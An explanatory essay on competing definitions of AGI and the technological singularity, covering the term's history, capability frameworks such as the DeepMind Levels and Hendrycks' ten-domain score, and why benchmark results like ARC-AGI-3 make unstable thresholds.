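# Defining AGI and the singularity: benchmark performance or change in the human environment

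## What the words AGI and singularity are used for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at about the human level or above. The technological singularity is a supposed point after which technology changes human life so fast or so deeply that earlier expectations fail. Both terms are decades old, and people still disagree about what would count as either. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He pointed to a very high test score and to the model's skill at operating a computer. Critics objected within days. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubted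 that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities and expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Brockman and Walsh meant different things by AGI, so they could both be right about Astra.

### Where the term came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, worried about arms races between countries whose factories and armies could run without people, and he used the term for the machines that would run them. He meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. The machines had to be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or planning a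 battle, but they did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

Gubrud also used the phrase "technological singularity", which he took from Vernor Vinge, for the runaway progress that might follow once such machines helped to improve themselves. His paper therefore distinguished AGI, a kind of machine, from the singularity, a change in the world that such machines might cause.

AI researchers overlooked the paper, and a second group arrived at the same phrase about five years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel later told MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit) that he thought this title too edgy, since specialised AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind,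 proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel writes that he did not love the name but took it because the other suggestions were worse. The book came out in 2005, and somebody showed him Gubrud's article only after that.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using an older term, "strong AI", for much the same idea. Goertzel objected that this term implied existing systems were weak, which seemed a needless insult to their builders. Deep Blue, for example, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was strong at chess. He also objected that "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, where it stood for a claim about whether computers have minds.

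Goertzel and Legg wanted a contrast with "narrow AI", meaning programs that do only one task, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls that the new term appealed to researchers who thought their field had lost sight of its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard the new term as a pejorative because it implied that some of her colleagues were doing the real work and the others were wasting their time. Both spoke to Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* in 2024. Bryson's objection has some merit, since some of the narrow work, including work on game-playing, later helped to advance the field as a whole.

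Defining AGI by contrast with narrow AI doesn't specify how good a general system has to be. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports an argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that a system's breadth and its level of ability are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate, yet people could ask them almost anything. Agüera y Arcas argues that if AGI requires only generality, it arrived with those models, as he and Peter Norvig wrote in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees even about the generality. He expects a truly intelligent system to learn better than people do from far less reading, whereas current models consume most of the internet. Because the term AGI never specified a level of ability, much of the dispute over Astra was already possible in 2002.

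### Three places to look

A person can judge whether AGI exists by examining a machine's internal workings, its performance on tasks, or the state of the world.

The best-known definition based on a machine's internal states comes from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he described "strong AI" as the claim, which he rejected, that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. Exam results alone can't establish that a machine meets this definition, because it depends on what happens inside the machine as it produces the answers.

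In 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" by what it can do: carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The definition doesn't depend on how the machine does this or whether anybody employs it.

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately left room for systems that lack many human abilities, which could qualify if they upended the economy. A highly capable system that its owners kept isolated would not qualify.

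Capability definitions, such as Müller and Bostrom's, treat AGI as a property of the system, judged by what the system can do. An environmental definition defines AGI or the singularity by the amount of change in the human environment, meaning people's material, economic, institutional and ecological surroundings. Karnofsky's definition is close to this type, although he was defining a different term.

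*Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, by the San Francisco writer Jasmine Sun, collects 21 definitions and descriptions, from a 1947 lecture by Alan Turing to a 2025 blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sun tags all but one of them by the kind of question they raise. She uses four tags because she separates performance on tasks from the ability to learn new tasks. The counts below are totals of her tags.

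| Sun's tag | The question behind it | Entries with the tag | An entry with this tag alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | Does the AI think in human-like ways? | 4 | Searle, 1980 |
| Generality | Can it learn tasks it hasn't seen? | 6 | François Chollet, 2019: intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills |
| Performance | Can it complete various tasks? | 16 | Müller and Bostrom, 2014 |
| Impacts | Will it have a big effect on society? | 6 | Karnofsky, 2016 |

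The tag counts add up to more than 21 because 11 entries have several tags. Most entries concern behaviour, with 18 of the 21 tagged for performance, generality or both. Only Karnofsky's rests on impacts alone. One person chose the entries, so the counts are a guide to what is in circulation, not a survey of opinion.

The tags also involve judgement calls. Sun applies both the performance and impacts tags to the "employment test" that the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Read literally, the test measures capability rather than change in the labour market, since a machine might be able to do a job for years before any employer gives it that job. A number of other definitions that mention jobs or economic value have the same ambiguity.

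In a companion essay, *agi (disambiguation)*, Sun argues that definitions have drifted over the decades towards what is measurable and achievable, and away from consciousness, agency or the ability to handle any new situation. For example, OpenAI's 2018 Charter described highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman's 2025 definition describes a system that tackles increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Altman's version lowers the standard from outperforming humans to matching them, replaces "most" with "many", and drops autonomy. Mitchell told Scientific American that, as robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions stopped including physical tasks, until AGI meant roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

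It is less clear why the drift happened. Sun reports that some people attribute it to companies turning from grand ambitions to products, while others suspect companies of watering down the term to hide slowing progress. We can't tell which explanation is right from the wording of the definitions.

### What people need a definition for

AGI was first used to name a research goal. Goertzel and his colleagues wanted a term to unite people who hoped to build thinking machines at a time when, as he told Musser, others took anybody with such plans for "a nutcase". The term could be vague because it only had to indicate the general direction of their research.

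Forecasts need a more precise definition, because everyone who answers the question should have the same event in mind. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts, they avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because they thought such words would tie the questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. They coined their own term instead.

AGI is also used as a term in contracts. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to support the building of AGI, and the terms of their partnership came to depend on whether OpenAI had reached it. Béchard, in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, describes the version that the companies signed on October 28, 2025. Microsoft would keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and would have rights to "post-AGI" models through 2032.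 A panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, and Béchard points out that the panel would have to decide how to do so.

Governments have also begun to mention AGI in strategies and policies, where the definition may determine which systems a rule covers and who is responsible for what those systems do. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit all the definitions.

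These uses suggest four demands on a definition.

- People can check it. Two observers with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, speaking to Information Age, asked the obvious questions: which humans, smarter at what, and using what tools?
- It comes early enough to act on. A government that wants safeguards ready before a dangerous machine exists gets little from a definition that people can only apply afterwards. Gubrud thought the same about arms control, which he expected to be much easier to set up in peacetime than in the middle of a confrontation.
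- It tracks what people care about. Chess was once a stand-in for thinking, and it was easy to check. Then Deep Blue won, and, as Béchard notes, chess suddenly mattered less to discussions of intelligence. Whatever people had been worried or excited about, it wasn't chess.
- It is hard to game. If money hangs on a declaration of AGI, somebody has a reason to declare it early or to put it off. Sun records a widespread suspicion that the terms of the Microsoft deal, as they stood before the 2025 revision, encouraged OpenAI to declare early. People can also move the line upwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that we redraw the border of "real" intelligence whenever a machine crosses it, to keep humans distinct.

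How much each requirement matters depends on what the definition is used for. The parties to a contract need a definition that they can check and can't game, but they may not mind if it is met late. A safety rule needs a definition that is met early, even if that causes some false alarms. The requirements also conflict, because a fixed test with a pass mark is easy to check but gives developers a target to train for. A transformation of the whole economy would be very hard to fake, but by the time everybody agreed it had happened, most of the chances to prepare would have passed.

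### Toner's case for dropping the term

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term AGI has stopped being useful. In a 2026 essay, she calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at the centre. She accepts that words can be fuzzy, as love and justice are. She argues that when every real system was narrow, all the definitions of AGI pointed in roughly the same direction, so speakers could use the term loosely and expect to be understood. Now that systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', listeners take the term to mean different things.

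Toner attributes the spread to AI abilities having turned out jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. If machines had advanced smoothly, say from mouse to chimpanzee to human level, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences in wording would hardly have mattered. Instead, they could meet some definitions years before others. She notes that serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and again in February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

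Altman seems to agree about the word. Information Age reports that he recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Sun held a similar view before Toner did, that AGI works better as the name of a worldview than of a milestone. She predicted that some company would declare AGI, perhaps after scoring highly on a set of benchmarks (fixed tasks with a scoring rule), that people would argue online about whether it counted, and that the outside world would look much the same as the day before. The first days of September 2026 largely fit her prediction.

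Toner finds two things that people still want the word for. Some want to say that AI has a long way to go before it hits a ceiling. For them she suggests plain description, or "superintelligence", which is just as fuzzy but far enough from present systems to work as a direction. Others want to predict a phase change, after which everything is different. That is also the usual business of the word "singularity". Here Toner asks speakers to name the milestone that they think would trigger the change. Her examples include:

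- AI research that needs no humans, which could set off an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, each round making the next faster or larger);
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause huge and permanent job losses;
- AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else;
- AI that is conscious or has moral status for some other reason.

Her argument is convincing against using "AGI" without a definition, but weaker as a case for giving up on definitions, because some of her replacements need defining too. "As adaptable as humans" raises every question that Johnson asked about "smarter". "Superintelligence" will presumably become as unclear as "AGI" if machines get close to it. People who have already written "AGI" into a contract or policy can't simply stop using the word, and have to say what they meant by it.

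Toner also suggests describing vivid events, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. She prefers energy to economic statistics because, as she understands it, some of the people who have thought hardest about this expect huge transformations that might not show up in economic figures. An observer could establish that AI research was fully automated by studying an AI company, but could notice tenfold energy growth in the outside world without examining a machine.

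## Definitions by what a system can do

A capability definition has to specify which tasks count and how well a system must do them. Researchers' answers range from every world a computer could simulate to ten abilities from human intelligence tests.

### Every computable test world

Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI to Goertzel, later looked for a definition of intelligence that would work for any machine, animal or person. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions by psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They wanted an absolute scale, whereas an IQ score only shows where a person stands within a group. A relative score would be awkward for machines, because some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the group would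 keep changing.

In their mathematical version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess, so the reward depends on learning as well as skill.

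The definition adds up the agent's results across all such games:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in light of the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
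- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over all the ways the game might go.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its rules.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth.
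- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weighting is also questionable in practice, because a realistic simulation of a hospital would need an enormous program, so an agent's success there would add almost nothing to its score.

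Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general method can find K. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and some of those might run forever without anyone being able to tell whether they will produce an answer. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe Υ as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can produce estimates that approach the true value but can never establish how close they are. The formula also doesn't specify what score would count as AGI or as human-level.

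"Environment" in this definition means a test world, such as the coin game or chess, not the human environment. An agent could have a very high Υ while running on an isolated computer and never affecting anyone's life.

### Learning as the measure

Legg and Hutter use chess to show why flexibility matters. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, made this sort of flexibility the core of his 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes the full definition, which makes that efficiency relative to a scope of tasks, the system's priors and experience, and the difficulty of generalising.

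Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten million practice games and the other after a thousand. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the second is more intelligent because it needed much less experience. This could change if programmers had built a strategy for the game into the second program, because it would then have started with stronger priors. Generalisation difficulty depends on how far the test differs from what the system has already met, so a program tested on familiar kinds of positions has an easier task than one tested on unfamiliar ones.

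This definition captures how efficiently a system learns, which a list of skills can miss because developers can often raise skill by adding training data. But a hospital choosing a diagnostic system will care more about its accuracy than about how many scans it needed in training. The definition is also hard to apply to a language model, because the tester has to know what was in a training set that may include much of the internet. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that Chollet's approach and the two that follow, from Google DeepMind and from Hendrycks and his co-authors, measure three different quantities. If so, better data on current models won't make their results converge.

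### Levels of performance and breadth

Legg later joined other researchers at Google DeepMind in a more practical attempt. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed six principles for a good one:

- Judge capabilities, not processes. A system doesn't have to think as people do or be conscious.
- Require both generality and performance. A model that attempts everything but is often wrong doesn't qualify.
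- Count cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but don't require physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
- Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do the work counts even if nobody uses it.
- Choose realistic tasks that people value, even if other tests are easier to score.
- Describe the path to AGI, not just a single endpoint.

The fourth principle excludes environmental definitions. Morris and colleagues object that requiring deployment would bring in legal, social and ethical hurdles unrelated to the technology. That is a good reason when the aim is to classify machines, but someone who wants to know whether daily life will change also has to consider those hurdles.

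Their grid has performance on one side and generality on the other. The general examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
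| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everybody | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system must reach a level's threshold on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. ChatGPT stayed at Level 1 because it was competent at writing short essays and simple code but not at mathematics or getting facts right. Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" the closest match to most earlier ideas of AGI.

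The percentiles make the grid look more exact than it is. Morris and colleagues didn't specify which tasks count. They expected that a system would have to pass a very high share of them, but less than 100%, and declined to commit to a figure such as 90%. In their view, people can show that a system isn't AGI by finding things that humans can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it is AGI takes longer, because testers have to keep inventing new tasks until the remaining failures are too obscure to matter.

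Google DeepMind published a second framework in March 2026, again co-written by Legg. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

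Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and a large sample of people. For each of the ten faculties, testers would then calculate the share of people the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten numbers with no overall score. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anybody in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

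The profiles in their paper are hypothetical, because good tests don't yet exist for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest on the website Kaggle to build the missing tests.

### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, go further and score particular models. They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and proficiency of its cognitive abilities. They choose which abilities to count using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or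 sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and build ten domains from the rest. Each domain contributes up to 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
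| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test memory storage, a user might ask for the ending of a story that the model read yesterday. The retrieval tests include a trick question about how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place. Both models could retrieve ideas quickly, but they scored zero on avoiding invented facts.

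Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact test. Anyone can grade the answers, so two graders can give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of equal weights is also a judgement.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its scores describe the AI of 2025 at the latest. Early in 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd made an informed guess in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it had software that let it work as an agent. He doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain.

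### What the average hides

Two systems with the same total score can be very different to work with. A system with full marks in nine of the ten domains and zero in long-term memory storage scores 90%, as does a system that gets 90% in every domain. The first could pass a law exam but be unable to remember its client from one meeting to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar example to warn against relying on the total, and they recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores.

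Other ways of combining the scores penalise the gap more heavily. The minimum is simply the lowest score. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Here is what happens to the first system as its memory improves, with full marks everywhere else:

| Memory storage | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
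| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both alternatives have problems. The geometric mean rises from 0% to 63% when memory improves by one point, which can't reflect how much more useful the system has become. The minimum has the opposite fault, because it would stay at zero if a model's memory did, even if the model went from terrible to superb in the other nine domains.

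Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies a family of means to the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He argues that strength in one ability can't make up for the absence of another, just as the weakest part of a machine can limit the whole. He calculates an average of 58% for GPT-5 and a geometric mean of 16%. The geometric mean would be zero if he didn't replace zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from collapsing, and the result depends heavily on the number chosen. In the example above, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 25%, while a thousandth gives 50%.

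Fourati's preferred measure averages the results across a range of means, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. He notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This comparison is weak support for his measure because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability aren't in the same units.

All these measures reach 100% only when every domain does, so the choice between them affects how close a system seems to AGI but not whether it counts as AGI under this definition. A straight line through the scores of 27% in 2023 and 57% in 2025 would reach 100% before 2030. Memory storage scored zero both times, so a line through its scores would never reach 100%.

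Researchers also disagree about whether workarounds count. Developers often compensate for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a very long text to read each time, or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such fixes "capability contortions", and argue that they are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, the software around it during a test, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. They also point out that a system with internet access can answer a history question without remembering any history. That may not matter to a user who only wants the answer, but it makes the question a poor test of memory.

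### Which humans?

"Human level" could refer to a typical person, a skilled person, the best person or humanity as a whole. The choice matters most for specialised work. A typical adult can't read a chest X-ray, so a machine could do it better than a typical adult and still be far too unreliable for a hospital. Todd finds comparisons with random people uninteresting because employers hire specialists for most jobs.

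Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, they would include only people who are literate and fluent in English. This standard is demanding when a system has to meet it across most cognitive tasks. A good surgeon isn't usually at the median of lawyers, programmers and translators as well, so no individual human would qualify as a Competent AGI, and the system is in effect being compared with a team of specialists.

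Burnell and colleagues use a different group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most people in such a sample aren't programmers or radiologists, so its median would be a low bar for professional work. The sample makes more sense for the basic faculties they want to test, such as attention and memory, which nearly everybody uses.

The "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues is harder to find in real life. They explain that a score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered all the tested areas, not somebody with a college degree. Those areas range from calculus and world history to musical rhythm, so most graduates would probably fall short of the threshold for AGI. The definition does not require the combined knowledge of all educated people, which would be a superhuman standard.

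Even after choosing a group, testers have to decide which tools its members may use. Majumdar (2026) objects in *The Relativity of AGI* that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human level" has no fixed reference point. One reader of Todd's essay says that a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without, and still more capable with mathematical software.

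Aguilera Briones illustrates how much can depend on these choices. He took the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The Levels framework, the ten-domain test and Chollet's approach did not, and an economic definition was inconclusive without data on whether AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so this is not an independent test.

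### Are humans general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think comparing AI with humans is a mistake because humans aren't general either. Evolution shaped people for the tasks that mattered to their survival. Walking and seeing feel easy to us but are hard for computers, while chess is hard for us but easy for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player of all time, but he has no chance against a modern chess program. On this view, we call him good at chess only because we compare him with other people. They also think we seem general to ourselves because we can't notice the problems our minds can't represent.

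They also argue that AGI definitions fail in one of three ways. Definitions that cover all computable tasks, such as Legg and Hutter's, aren't feasible, since no system with finite resources could be good at everything. Definitions that refer to human abilities, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, are inconsistent because they call a limited range of tasks general. OpenAI's definition, which covers most economically valuable work, is impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

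Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as an alternative. An SAI can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also learn useful things that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which makes SAI close to Chollet's definition. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because concentrating resources on a few tasks should give better results than spreading them over many.

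Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are probably right, but this does little to undermine the ordinary meaning of "general". A general hospital doesn't treat every disease. Morris and colleagues accept that individual people perform unevenly across tasks and call them generally intelligent anyway. Majumdar agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that humans meet no formal standard of generality, but concludes that anyone who claims a system is general has to say over which tasks and with what resources. A definition that names its tasks and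 its comparison group can meet that requirement and still use the word "general".

The objection to Legg and Hutter is also weaker than it looks. They offer a scale for comparing agents, which can be useful even if no agent ever reaches the top. Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats all others when every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter's scale doesn't meet that condition because it gives simple environments more weight.

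SAI has some of the faults that its proponents find in other definitions. It still uses human performance as a threshold. Speed of adaptation is a clear measure only once the tasks are chosen, and the definition limits these to "important" ones without specifying who decides which tasks are important. If a system quickly learned to design drugs but could never learn to comfort a patient, a chemist might consider it an SAI and a nurse might not.

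## Why a benchmark score makes a poor threshold

A definition of AGI that names its tasks and its comparison group still needs a pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues set theirs at 100% on their ten domains, and some AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus depend partly on named tests. A test used as a threshold must be more exact than one used in ordinary research. Researchers comparing two models can often tolerate a rough test, because many of its errors affect both models. But when a score determines whether AGI exists, a few faulty questions or a change of software can reverse the answer.

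### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's best-known result comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of puzzle tests that Chollet began. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by trying moves.

The score for each completed level is (h ÷ a)², where h is the number of moves a median human player needed and a is the number the AI system used. If the human needed 10 moves and the system needed 100, the system gets 1%. Later levels count for more, a cap limits the credit for very fast solutions, and the final score is an average across all games.

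The foundation, usually called ARC Prize, ran Astra under two harnesses and published both sets of results on the day of the model's release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. These are four of them, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
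|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains from one move to the next. Under the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses the record when a game gets long. This difference mattered more than the effort setting. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher under the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort under the Standard harness.

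OpenAI had already found the same effect with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

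There are reasonable arguments for either harness. People playing the games can remember their earlier thinking, and OpenAI's customers get the memory features too, so it seems odd to test the model without them. But ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. It also has a reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This is a weaker objection to the Provider Adapter, which supplies general memory features and no strategies for particular games.

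ARC Prize now reports both scores, which is sensible for research but little help with a threshold. Suppose a contract had defined AGI as 85% on ARC-AGI-3, the same percentage ARC Prize required for its grand prize on the earlier tests. One of Astra's scores would have met that definition and the other would not.

The choice of harness also affects how large the advance looks. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which come from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement in a single generation.

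Even the human standard is less clear than it sounds. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The hidden games are harder, so Astra probably outscored the average tester under both harnesses.

ARC Prize still did not call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a top score would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated this in September. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

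### A new test after each success

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice and is planning a third replacement. Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

| Test | Introduced | What the player does | An early score | A later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, in about 30 seconds for a person | About 20% (2020 competition winner) | 53.5% (2024 competition) |
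| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Solves similar puzzles with several steps, in about 300 seconds for a person | 3% (OpenAI's o3, 2025) | 24% (2025 competition winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learns an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The competition scores come from entrants with limited computing power, so they understate what the largest models could do. Scores can also fall sharply when the test changes. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that a low-effort version of o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, but that o3 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where the average person scored 60%.

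People who think AGI has arrived can fairly complain about moving the goalposts, because no machine will ever pass if every success leads to a harder test. Hofstadter described the same habit in his remark about the border of "real" intelligence.

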